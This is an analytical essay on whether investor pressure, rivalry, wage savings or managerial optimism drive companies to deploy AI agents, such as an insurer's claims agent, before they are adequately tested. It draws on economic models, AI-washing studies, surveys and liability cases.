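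A company could test whether targets lead to early deployment by introducing them in some teams before others, then comparing how much agent-written code goes live without review and how many faults follow. Tracing the targets to investors is harder, because a company may have other reasons for setting them. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted its employees' AI sessions as training data for its next coding model.

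### Supplier sales targets

A supplier's sales staff could push an adopter to deploy too soon, especially if they earn commission on tokens. This is the least documented of the mechanisms, because suppliers seldom publish how they pay their sales staff. Roytburg noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are heavily invested in the technology they urge their own employees to use, but this example concerns employees rather than customers. A customer such as an insurer can also refuse, so sales pressure would work only on a customer that cannot judge the agent's readiness or has its own reasons to hurry.

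If investor pressure on suppliers leads their customers to deploy agents too early, customers' launches should cluster at the end of suppliers' financial quarters, when sales staff are trying to meet quotas, and those launches should fail more often than others. Evidence that suppliers pay commission only once an agent is in production would strengthen the case.

### Why long-term shareholders might not stop it

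Shareholders who plan to keep their shares for years should want proper testing, and it seems even impatient ones should too. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that when a company invests in modernization, its share price can rise at once, so traders can gain without holding the stock until the investment pays off. By this reasoning, investors would pay more for an insurer that tests its agent well, and a manager who cares about the share price would test more. The economist Michael Jensen, whom Stein was answering, held that short-sightedness becomes a problem when managers care too little about share prices.

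Jensen's reasoning works for investments that shareholders can see, such as a new factory, but the quality of testing is hard to see from outside. Suppose two insurers each truthfully announce that an agent settles 40% of their claims under human oversight. One tested its agent on 10,000 difficult claims and gives reviewers time to read each file. The other tested on 200 easy claims, and its reviewers approve a decision every 30 seconds. A shareholder who asks for the pass rate will learn little, because it depends on which claims the insurer chose. The careful insurer also reports higher costs and a later launch, so shareholders may prefer the careless one.

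Investors can still punish the company when failures emerge, but by then the executive may have left, and outsiders may not know whether the failures were due to haste or bad luck. Patient owners help, because managers who expect to hold their shares for years give up less future profit to improve current results. Patient owners help less if the executive expects to change jobs before the errors come to light.

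Jensen also pointed to research showing that share prices rose when companies announced more investment, and inferred that managers who care about the share price do not underinvest. Stein replied that if myopic managers approve only exceptionally profitable projects, investors should welcome every project they announce. A rise in a company's share price on news of an AI agent therefore doesn't show that the company tested the agent enough.

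This view is also hard to disprove, because outsiders can't easily judge the quality of a company's tests and a critic can describe any early launch as hidden borrowing. Stein conceded that accounting data cannot rule out many kinds of myopia. A defender of investor pressure can reply that it cuts waste, including tests that find nothing, and outsiders would struggle to tell those tests from valuable ones.

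Still, the view can be tested against evidence. Executives have little to gain from deploying an agent early if its errors surface within days, as when it pays the wrong supplier, because they still hold their jobs and shares when the damage appears. Wrongful refusals of claims may take a year to come to light. If financial pressure is the cause, premature deployment should be more common in work like refusing claims than in work like paying suppliers, and less common wherever independent auditors test the agent and publish what they find.

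## The view that pressure produces talk and caution instead

Skeptics expect demands for returns to produce mostly AI washing, which means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of or investment in AI. An insurer's chief executive who faces analysts next week can easily tell them that AI is transforming claims handling, and saying so doesn't put any customer's claim at risk. Deploying an agent takes months, and if it fails, the chief executive has to explain that too.

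They also expect pressure to make real deployments more cautious. When investors ask what AI earns, finance chiefs ask the same about each project, and if no one has a good answer, the project may lose its budget before it reaches a customer. Stringham (2026), a consultant who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, welcomed investors' doubts for this reason in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*. Stringham sees too many budgets "built around press releases and fear of falling behind" and wants boards to take a month or two to find problems that AI could solve before they spend more on it.

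But companies can both talk up AI and deploy agents too early. In Stein's model of managerial myopia, managers who want a higher share price now start with whatever does the least harm later. They would usually make claims about AI before skipping tests, but a manager who needed to raise the price further could do both. The skeptics have to show that companies make the claims without also rushing deployment.

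### What companies say and whom they hire

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 American public companies said about AI with the staff they employed. Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, left out information and technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it. Every company in the sample had discussed AI on at least one earnings call between early 2016 and mid-2024.

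To measure talk, Li took executives' prepared remarks from the calls and, for each year, used an algorithm to find the 100 terms most closely related to "AI". Li then had ChatGPT answer questions about the passages containing those terms, and kept only passages about current, in-house investment that required AI skills from employees. A company's score depends on the share of its remarks made up of these terms. To measure action, Li used employees' résumés to calculate the share of positions that involved AI, which averaged 0.39%. Companies that increased this share went on to file more AI patents, so it seems to reflect real investment.

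Li then tested whether talk predicts staffing up to two years later. In simplified form, the equation is

staff(t) = β₁·talk(t−1) + β₂·talk(t−2) + … + β₈·talk(t−8) + company effect + other factors

staff(t) is a company's share of AI positions in quarter *t*, and each β measures how much talk in an earlier quarter predicts that share. The company effect controls for whatever stays constant about a company, so Li compares each company with itself at other times.

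Talk predicts staffing well without the company effect, because large, rich companies do more of both, but the relationship disappears when the effect is included. When a company talked about AI more than it usually did, it employed no more AI staff than usual over the next eight quarters. The estimates are precise enough to rule out, at each of the eight intervals, an increase of more than about 0.015 standard deviations in staffing for one standard deviation of extra talk. Before 2019, however, companies that began to talk more later employed more AI staff.

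In a conference poster of the same title, Li counted 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about AI and then did no AI hiring for two years. Most involved manufacturers.

Managers had a short-term incentive to talk about AI. One standard deviation of extra talk was associated with a share price gain of about 0.2% over the three days around an earnings announcement, while extra AI staff brought no immediate gain. Within a year, the gain from talk had become a loss of 1.9%, while one standard deviation of extra AI staff was associated with a gain of 9.3%. The long-run figures are less secure than the short-run ones. In the 2025 paper, the one-year gain from AI staff was about 25%, and the market penalized talk only when no AI staffing followed.

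Li also studied managers' incentives, treating the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as a moment when talk about AI became more valuable. Li compared the fifth of companies whose chief executives gained most from a 1% rise in the share price with the fifth whose chief executives gained least. After the release, the first group increased its talk about AI by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the second, but its AI staffing by only 0.035 standard deviations more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This measure of incentives is imperfect because it counts shares that a chief executive will hold for decades as well as shares about to be sold, and in Stein's model only shares about to be sold encourage short-sightedness.

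Companies about to sell new stock provide a better test of Stein's model. On earnings calls within a week of a planned stock sale, companies talked far more about AI without employing more AI staff, and investors rewarded this talk roughly seven times as strongly as at other times.

Li's findings are good evidence that share prices encourage empty talk, but they concern disclosure and hiring and have almost no bearing on agents. An insurer that buys a claims agent from a supplier may not hire anybody with AI skills, and Li excluded talk about outsourced AI. If the insurer announced its agent on an earnings call and deployed it a month later without proper tests, Li would count neither the announcement nor the deployment. The data also end in mid-2024, before most companies had agents to deploy.

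### Pressure from rivals, and evidence from China

Companies may also exaggerate because of their rivals. *Caught up in the AI rat race* ranked companies against their peers on reported and actual AI investment, and counted it as AI washing when a company ranked higher on reported investment. Companies exaggerated more when their peers were advancing technologically. To check that the peers' progress was the cause, the paper used changes outside the companies' control, such as AI breakthroughs and state tax credits for research. The effect vanished where companies worried about giving away secrets.

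The companies that exaggerated their AI claims attracted more capital but operated less efficiently than companies that reported accurately. Because the measure is a difference in ranks, it identifies companies that claim more than their peers but not how much of any claim is false. An insurer's boasts about AI are also harder to interpret because they may be a response to a competitor's boast as well as to an analyst's question.

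Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied non-financial companies listed on China's mainland exchanges from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured talk by multiplying the frequency of AI terms in company reports by an AI model's rating of the exaggeration in the companies' investor slides. They measured action by combining patents on core algorithms, AI assets on the balance sheet and the pay of key technical staff. Talk again did not predict action, especially at companies that had trouble raising money. Share prices of the companies that exaggerated most rose at first and fell later. Long-term investors, including social security funds, often detected the exaggeration by visiting the companies, and reduced their holdings.

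Talk fails to predict action here too, which is less surprising than in Li's study because Wen and Guo built exaggeration into their measure of talk. Still, the pattern holds in two very different stock markets. The site visits also suggest that some shareholders can see the quality of a company's testing if they go and look, which limits the earlier argument that they cannot. But an investor who can check that engineers exist may still be unable to judge whether they tested an agent on hard enough claims.

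### Canceled and delayed projects

Budget decisions are more directly tied to deployment than hiring is. According to PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value*, nearly half of 2,145 senior leaders surveyed by the accounting firm KPMG in spring 2026 said their organizations had narrowed, delayed or paused agent deployments after operating costs began to exceed the value produced. Average planned AI spending for the next year was $188 million, almost unchanged from $186 million a quarter earlier. Only 7% reported an established return on investment.

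These companies were economizing but had not given up on AI. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 76% of the same leaders credited AI with meaningful business value, up 12 percentage points in a quarter, and 79% said they would keep it a priority even in a recession. TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* reports a similar attitude in the United States. Among companies in EY's survey that used token-priced tools, 98% had reconsidered some part of their approach because of the cost, but the survey showed no broad retreat from investment.

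Caution about cost is also different from caution about reliability. If the insurer's finance chief asks why the claims agent costs more than it saves, the head of claims could cancel it, restrict it to simple claims, or dismiss the adjusters who check its decisions. All three reduce the cost, but dismissing the adjusters makes the agent more dangerous. KPMG's figure would be stronger evidence for the skeptics if it showed that companies had kept their reviewers.

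Companies can also avoid deploying too early by stopping weak projects before production. S&P Global (2025) found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year, so most of these companies' projects never reached a customer. But the survey dates from late 2024 and covers AI in general, and S&P Global linked the failures to organizations trying to deliver generative AI projects quickly, which sounds more like haste than caution. Companies certainly had weak projects to stop. In Gartner's (2026) survey of 782 IT infrastructure and operations leaders in late 2025, only 28% of AI uses had fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, and 20% had failed outright.

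A project that a company withdraws after an incident may well have gone live too early. Gartner (2026) predicted in May that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after incidents in production. That would weaken the skeptics' case, although people often cite such forecasts as signs of a healthy correction.

The research firms Gartner and Forrester produce many of the forecasts in this field and also run surveys, so it is easy to mistake their forecasts for reports of what has happened. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* predicted that companies would delay 25% of their planned AI spending into 2027 as finance chiefs became more involved, and Forrester expected financial rigor to slow production deployments. The table compares this and other forecasts with the closest evidence of what happened.

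| Forecast | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Companies delay 25% of planned 2026 AI spending into 2027 (Forrester) | A "year of more cautious spending" across all budgets, with no figure for AI (Forrester) |
| Companies cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 (Gartner, cited by Stringham) | 54% of enterprises have abandoned agentic projects over unclear value, but this counts companies, not projects (SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026)) |
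| 40% of enterprises demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 after incidents (Gartner) | 49% narrowed, delayed or paused agent deployments, but because of cost (PPC Land) |
| Consumer marketers scale back a third of AI initiatives in 2027 (Sugue (2026), in *Forrester warns AI costs will cut B2C marketing plans*) | Not yet due |

SnapLogic sells software for connecting business systems to agents, and a company that dropped one project out of twenty would count toward its 54%.

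Delay may only postpone the problem. More than 80% of the leaders in Forrester's latest budget survey expected larger budgets over the next 12 months, and Gibson (2026) reported in *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend* that Forrester expects AI's record share of technology budgets to increase the pressure to prove its value. Forrester itself expects both caution and haste. For 2026, it also predicted that pressure to cut costs would lead companies to deploy customer-facing chatbots and agents too early. For 2027, it predicts a global outage from faulty AI-generated code, as software development outpaces testing.

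More large companies were scaling agents in McKinsey's 2026 survey than a year earlier, so scrutiny has not stopped agents from spreading, but it may have kept people in charge of them. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 leaders responsible for business software in mid-2025, and only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight. That was early in the spread of agents, and the figure has probably risen since.

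### Liability, insurance and securities law

A company that deploys an agent is usually responsible for what the agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The damages were only about 650 Canadian dollars, but an agent that repeats one error across thousands of insurance claims could cost a company much more.

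Companies can normally insure against such bills, but some insurers no longer want to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which are more relevant to wrongly refused claims.

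In the release model described earlier, an exclusion raises the cost of each fault that surfaces in use. If it doubles the claims agent's extra cost per fault from $50,000 to $100,000 and the other invented numbers stay the same, the cheapest release date moves from week 23 to week 30, and five faults remain instead of ten. An exclusion also makes managers face the risk when the company renews its policy, before anything has gone wrong, so it can counteract short-sightedness in a way the threat of a later lawsuit does not.

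Some insurers do offer cover. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If the price depends on test results, companies have a reason to test, but otherwise the cover removes one of their reasons to wait.

Securities law, by contrast, punishes false statements rather than early deployment. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, it brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders still required human help.

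Such cases make companies more careful about what they say, which weakens the argument that they risk little by exaggerating their use of AI. The cases could also encourage deployment. If the insurer has told shareholders that its agent settles 40% of claims and the true figure is 15%, it can correct the statement and accept a fall in its share price, or it can let the agent settle more claims. The fines are small, so few managers would probably deploy an agent only to avoid the SEC, but enforcement against AI washing doesn't make an untested agent safer.

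### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one supplier that has acted cautiously under new pressure from shareholders. On November 30, 2026, soon after the company's stock market listing, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

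A newly listed company would be unlikely to delay training and pause releases if investors always pushed companies to hurry. But the delay in training may not cost much. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate does not cover the pause on releases, which probably costs more because it keeps new products from most customers.

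The pause is also meant to stop people from misusing a model. An insurer needs a different kind of caution, because a model with excellent filters can still misread a plumber's invoice. Nor does the pause restrict what customers do with the models they already have. Anthropic's decision shows that a supplier can resist pressure for a time, but Anthropic is only one company and has long presented itself as unusually concerned with safety.

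### Slow organizations

Companies may also move too slowly to deploy agents early, even if their investors want them to. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capability. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks.

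Before an agent in the insurer's claims department can pay anybody, engineers have to connect it to old policy records, lawyers have to approve its letters, and managers have to decide who handles appeals. A chief executive can demand results by December, but staff still have to clean up 20 years of badly labeled files. If most companies are like this, investor pressure will produce many pilots and few agents in core processes.

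But some parts of an organization change faster than others. An administrator might switch on an agent built into an insurer's existing software in an afternoon, while training adjusters to catch its errors takes months. In that case, slow organizational change delays oversight but not deployment. Staff may also see an agent do well on tasks that are easy to check, such as extracting amounts from invoices, and then trust it too much on open-ended ones, such as judging whether damage was gradual or sudden. The argument that organizations change slowly is therefore more reassuring about agents that need new systems and procedures than about those that fit into existing ones.

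### How talk can become a commitment

Critics of the skeptical view reply that talk meant as a substitute for deployment can later become a reason to deploy. If a chief executive tells analysts that an agent will settle 40% of claims by December, analysts can ask about it every quarter, and managers may build the figure into internal targets and budgets.

Li's results don't rule out that companies buy agents to back up their talk. The market rewarded talk within days but penalized empty talk only over the following year, which gives a manager several quarters to produce something real. Hiring AI specialists is slow and expensive, while buying an agent is faster and would not show up in Li's measures. Before 2019, when companies had few ready-made AI products to buy, more talk led to more AI staff. The later disconnect between talk and hiring could mean that companies stopped following through,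 or that they started buying AI instead of building it.

Skeptics can answer that executives have many ways out of a promise. They can redefine what counts as settled by AI, move the date, or talk about something newer. Vague claims about transformation commit them to nothing, and even a specific promise may lead a company to test harder because failure would be more embarrassing. Researchers could test this by collecting earnings-call promises that include a number and a date, then checking whether the companies that made them launched their agents on time and with worse test results than companies that had promised nothing.

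## The view that competition, cost cutting or sound judgment explains early deployment

An insurer owned by its policyholders faces no pressure from shareholders, but it might still deploy a claims agent early because a rival is about to, because adjusters are expensive, or because its managers think the agent is ready. People who stress such motives argue that something other than investors drives early deployment. They also make the separate claim that early deployment is often right.

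### Racing a rival

Economists' standard model of such a race comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring interest, that two identical insurers can each deploy a claims agent at any time in the next two years. Deploying gets cheaper as models improve and leave fewer errors to put right. In month *t* it costs

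k(t) = $5,000 × (24 − t)²

That is $2 million in month 4, $500,000 in month 14 and $180,000 in month 18. The agent saves an insurer $60,000 a month. While only one insurer has an agent, its faster payments also attract customers from its rival. They are worth $50,000 a month to the insurer with the agent and $40,000 a month to the rival, which has higher costs. The customers go back once both insurers have agents.

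An insurer with no competitor should wait as long as another month cuts the cost of deploying by more than the $60,000 it gives up by waiting. In month t, the cost falls by $10,000 × (24 − t). That fall shrinks to $60,000 in month 18, so the insurer deploys then.

With two insurers, the second to deploy gains $100,000 a month, from the $60,000 saving and the $40,000 of business it wins back, so it deploys in month 14. Each insurer would therefore like to go first, ideally in month 13. But if one plans on month 13, the other does better by going slightly earlier, and the first then does better by going earlier still. This continues back to month 4, when the first to deploy earns $150,000 a month more than its rival for ten months but spends $1.5 million more on deployment, so it gains nothing by being first. Without any pressure from investors, the insurers deploy in months 4 and 14, both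 earlier than either would alone, and each ends up $480,000 worse off than if both had waited until month 18.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that companies may both wait rather than race to launch if the gain from going first is small enough. In this example, an insurer that launched in month 13 would get only one month's lead and would end up $75,000 worse off than if it waited until month 18. But both insurers will keep waiting only if each can respond quickly to the other's launch. If the rival needs a month to react, an insurer gains $45,000 by launching in month 17 instead of 18, so it no longer has reason to wait. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) finds that when companies can act only at set intervals, racing is the only equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy. Companies need months to connect an agent to their systems, so mutual waiting between insurers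 looks unstable.

Doubts about the technology can also stop a race. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model in which the first company to adopt reveals to everybody whether the technology works. Companies race if success is likely, but if it is doubtful enough, each prefers the other to go first. The more insurers doubt that agents are reliable, the less they should race.

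The evidence Hoppe reviews is mixed. American newspapers whose only local rival had closed were less likely to adopt offset presses in the 1960s, which fits the racing model. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign of the effects such models predict. Across 50 product markets, later entrants did better on average, and almost half the pioneers failed. Managers may race anyway if they overestimate the advantage of being first.

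### Copying other companies

Some companies follow others even when no customers are at stake. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) distinguishes between copying what is common, which makes a company look legitimate, and copying what visibly succeeds. Even companies that try to copy what works may copy a success that has not happened, because they see an insurer's launch and announced savings long before they see its wrongful refusals.

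*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of 300 companies in which a small language model, Qwen3-8B, decided for each company whether to adopt AI and whether to insure against its errors. The simulation ran for 300 days, three times with insurance available and three times without. With insurance available, 84% of companies were using AI by the end and bankruptcies averaged 1.3, compared with 75% and 4.3 without it.

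In one decision, the model played a medium-sized financial company with a cautious starting position. It noted that most of the market had adopted AI, wrote that "we're falling behind competitors if we wait longer", and decided to adopt it too. It was still somewhat cautious, choosing the most expensive supplier for its safety and accuracy.

The simulation has no investors, so they cannot have caused this decision. It also has no competitive race, because a company's cash depends on its own trading, its gains and losses from AI, and what it pays and receives under its contracts. A company loses nothing when a rival adopts, so this one gave up its caution to avoid a penalty that did not exist. In another decision, the model had a technology company adopt when nobody else had, because this could give it a competitive edge. The model therefore used competition as a reason to adopt both when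 most companies had done so and when none had.

A simulation like this can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce an outcome, and researchers can change one thing, such as the availability of insurance, while holding the rest fixed. It cannot show how often real executives give in to such pressure. Language models are trained on a great deal of business writing about falling behind and may be repeating it. A model's stated reason also may not be what determined its choice.

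Yuan and colleagues also built part of the result into the rules. A company can adopt AI only if the model scores adoption high enough on a scale from 0 to 1, and this threshold falls by roughly 0.1 as AI use among the company's neighbors rises from almost nothing to about half. The model's score rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 when neighbors went from none using AI to all using it. The falling threshold probably did more to spread AI than the model's scores did.

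### Saving wages and believing in the agent

Saving on wages gives any owner a reason to deploy early. The insurer with no competitor deployed in month 18. If adjusters' pay rose until the agent saved $90,000 a month instead of $60,000, the insurer would deploy in month 15. That would be right for the insurer, though not necessarily for its customers. A charity or public agency on a tight budget has the same incentive.

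Executives may also deploy early because they think agents work. For *AI Radar 2026*, BCG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. About 90% of the chief executives believed agents would bring measurable returns in 2026, and 94% would keep investing in AI at current or higher levels even if it did not pay off within a year. Judging by these answers, they don't seem to be deploying agents only to satisfy impatient shareholders. But half of the chief executives also believed their jobs depended on AI paying off, which gave them a reason to sound confident.

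Sincere optimists can still deploy too early. In a model by the economist Richard Jensen, which Hoppe also describes, a company starts with a guess about whether a technology is worth adopting, revises it as evidence arrives, and adopts the technology once it is confident enough. Suppose a pilot is 1.5 times as likely to succeed if the claims agent is ready than if it isn't, and the insurer deploys at 90% confidence. A head of claims who starts out 75% confident reaches 91% after three successful pilots and deploys. One who starts at 30% is only 59% confident after the same three pilots and needs eight in total. If the agent is not ready, the optimist is more likely to deploy it anyway and learn of the problem from customers.

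### Telling these motives from investor pressure

Each motive should lead to early deployment in different places.

| Motive | Where early deployment should be most common | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pressure | Listed companies, especially those about to sell stock | Similar private companies and nonprofits deploy just as early |
| Racing a rival | Markets where customers switch easily, whoever owns the companies | Monopolies and public agencies deploy just as early |
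| Copying others | Organizations whose peers have adopted, even if they share no customers | Timing is unrelated to what peers do |
| Saving wages | Work with expensive or scarce staff | Companies deploy early where agents save little labor |
| Belief in the agent | Organizations whose leaders were already optimistic | Internal records show that leaders doubted the agent |

Ownership is an imperfect guide to investor pressure. A private company may answer to lenders or to a private equity fund that wants to sell it within a few years. Public agencies usually have no competitors, so if one deploys later than a listed insurer, the reason could be its lack of competitors or its lack of shareholders. A fairer comparison would be between listed and policyholder-owned insurers that compete for the same customers, use the same agent and have similar test results.

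Even then, the motives are hard to separate, because investors often demand returns when competitors report them. Suppose a rival announces that its agent settles 40% of claims. Analysts ask our insurer for its own figure, and the head of claims brings the launch forward. The analysts might not have asked if the rival had announced nothing, and their question may have led the head of claims to act before seeing whether any customers left. BCG reported that Western chief executives were more likely than Eastern ones to say they invest in AI to avoid falling behind or because they feel pressure. That finding combines the two motives, which many executives might also struggle to separate.

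Researchers could compare how insurers respond to the same announcement by a rival. If policyholder-owned insurers brought their launches forward by two months and listed ones by five, this would suggest that investor pressure accounted for the three-month difference. That estimate could be too low if the rival made its announcement to please its own shareholders, because investor pressure would then have affected the policyholder-owned insurers too, through competition.

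### Why early deployment can be right

An early launch may be a good decision. Some faults appear only in use, because tests on old claims cannot show how customers will respond to the agent's questions or whether adjusters will read its recommendations properly. With each month of delay, the company also loses whatever productivity the agent would have added. Companies have often been slow to adopt technologies that proved worthwhile. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964, according to Hoppe. By 1980 it made up 80% of the country's steel capacity.

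Tewari compares deploying now, running a pilot and waiting when better AI models are coming. With illustrative numbers, if the company's system can capture 80% of the coming improvement, deploying now is worth 0.358 units, a pilot 0.117 and waiting 0.014. If the system can capture only 20%, deploying now loses 0.098 units and the pilot is best. Rapid progress therefore favors early deployment mainly for companies that can replace the underlying AI model without rebuilding everything around it.

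But Tewari's numbers assume that a pilot teaches a company twice as much as full use does, which seems generous to pilots. If full use taught as much as the pilot, deploying now would be worth 0.122 and would narrowly beat the pilot even at 20%. (Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI.)

Suppliers have a further reason to release early, because one patch can repair every copy. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora and colleagues found that a larger market strengthens this incentive but has no such effect on the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a maker of physical goods would, but also invests more in support after release.

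In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues added a competitor to their model. The company whose product was worth more to customers then released it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also invested more in patching. Arora and colleagues had concluded that a monopolist releases later than is best for society, so competition that leads to an earlier release can be an improvement.

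This argument is stronger for suppliers than for adopters, because a patch does not correct the claims an agent has already got wrong. It also depends on vendors fixing what they sell, and *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that competition affected how long vendors took to release patches.

### When waiting is worth more

The case for deploying early is weakest when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a claims agent would save $60,000 a month but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $2 million of harm to customers before anybody noticed. Another month of testing would reveal the flaw. If *q* is the chance of the flaw, *H* the harm it would do, *u* the share of that harm the insurer could later undo, and *b* the benefit of deploying a month sooner, the insurer should wait when

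q × H × (1 − u) > b

If the insurer can undo none of the harm, waiting avoids an expected $200,000 of harm at a cost of $60,000, so the insurer should wait. If it can undo 80%, waiting avoids only $40,000 of harm, so it should deploy. The two options break even when it can undo 70%.

A company may still undervalue waiting. Tewari's model treats the money a company has sunk into deployment as the irreversible part and leaves out harm to customers. An insurer that follows such a model would be careful with its integration budget but might not guard against harm to its customers' homes. Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits may lose business to a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which concerns the race to build artificial general intelligence, traces to the 1980s the finding that competition can make companies deploy earlier than is best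 even for themselves.

Waiting also doesn't help if the company learns nothing in the meantime. If only real claims would reveal the flaw, another month of tests on old files just delays its discovery. The insurer can instead give the agent authority over real claims in stages, starting with small payments and leaving every refusal to an adjuster. It can absorb a mistaken $400 payment, and an adjuster can correct a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out to the family.

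## What investors ask for and what executives report

Investors can push companies into deploying agents too early only if they want quick returns from those same companies. Surveys show plenty of impatience among investors, but much of it concerns AI suppliers' data centers.

### A year of worry about overinvestment

In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers around the world, the share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said too little by 20 percentage points in November 2025. *For the first time in 20 years* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that managers had last leaned this way in August 2005. Bank of America attributed the change to the size of AI capital expenditure and how companies were financing it.

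The worry grew over the following year, though not steadily. The table combines Lichtenberg's figures with those in Henderson's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026), Jones's *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August* (2026), John's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026).

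| Survey | Fund managers | Companies are overinvesting | An AI bubble is the biggest risk to markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 202 | net 20% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 162 | about 35% | 25% |
| August 2026 | 180 | – | 32% |
| November 2026 | 169 | 38% | 34% |

The February and November 2026 figures for overinvestment were both records. John gave the latest one as a plain share, but Bloomberg's report in the newspaper *Al Bayan* described it as a net figure. If it is net, the plain share is at least as high.

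Investors' opinions can change within weeks. In August, 71% of managers expected none of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, to announce a cut in capital expenditure that year. By November, 52% expected at least one to announce a cut within six months. Chip shares had fallen 27% since early October, so managers may have been reacting to prices as much as to new information about AI. If an insurer takes 18 months to build and test a claims agent, investors will change their minds several times before it finishes.

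Bank of America sells research and trading services to fund managers, so it has less to gain than a consulting firm from persuading companies to start AI projects. But it asks the managers about overinvestment by companies in general, while they worry mostly about a few suppliers.

### Why spending less is different from deploying sooner

Only 16% of managers in the November 2026 survey wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). The bank's strategists summed up the result as "pause AI capex". Masoni reported in *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting* that in February, managers had preferred stronger balance sheets to more capital spending. About 35% wanted chief executives to prioritize balance sheets, according to interactive investor's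 *Why fund managers are uber bullish despite AI concerns*.

A supplier can satisfy these investors by ordering fewer chips, which does not require an insurer to put an agent in its claims department. Building fewer data centers might even slow deployment. If computing became scarce, suppliers could charge more per token, and customers might drop agents that were barely worth running.

The same complaint has a different effect on spending that a supplier can no longer cancel. Once Amazon has signed a long lease on a data center, it can improve the return mainly by selling more of the building's capacity. Investors who think Amazon has built too much may lead it to order less next year, while giving its sales staff more reason to push customers from trials into full use this year. Worries about debt could add to this pressure, because a company that has borrowed heavily needs revenue by the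 time its payments are due. When Bank of America asked in November where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% of managers named hyperscalers' bonds, ahead of private credit at 30%.

This is a plausible route from investors to the insurer, but the fund manager surveys do not show that any supplier has taken it.

### How share prices have reacted

Investors have not consistently punished AI spending. Henderson reported that when the big technology companies announced their spending plans in early 2026, Microsoft's shares fell by the most in almost six years because investors worried about how long its investments would take to pay off. Meta's shares rose more than 11% after it announced ambitious plans.

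Investors' reactions to the two companies reversed after the October earnings reports. Shares of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon fell, while investors welcomed Microsoft's cloud growth and cash flow.

An executive at another supplier could reasonably conclude that investors will tolerate heavy spending from a company whose customers are visibly using its products. That gives suppliers a motive to increase usage. That motive is closer to a push for deployment than anything in the fund manager surveys.

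Still, four companies are a small sample, and a share price on the day after an earnings report reflects everything in the report. These reactions also don't show how investors would treat an insurer that delayed deploying its agent. The rewards look much smaller for companies that use AI rather than sell it. In Li's study of earnings calls, a large increase in talk about AI was associated with a share price gain of only about 0.2%.

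### What investors want from adopters

The best evidence on companies adopting AI comes from BCG's *Investors Believe in AI* (2026), a survey of 544 institutional investors in 16 countries. About nine in ten were portfolio managers or analysts at firms that buy shares. BCG ran the survey from March 23 to April 10 and published it in July. Its questions about AI strategy and spending excluded AI-focused technology companies, so the answers concern businesses such as our insurer.

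BCG asked investors when AI would have "a materially positive impact" on growth and profitability across most industries. 36% thought it had already begun, 17% expected it within 12 months and 34% expected it in one to two years, so 87% thought it had begun or would begin within two years. This is a forecast for the economy, not a deadline for any one company, but an insurer with no results by the spring of 2028 would disappoint most of them.

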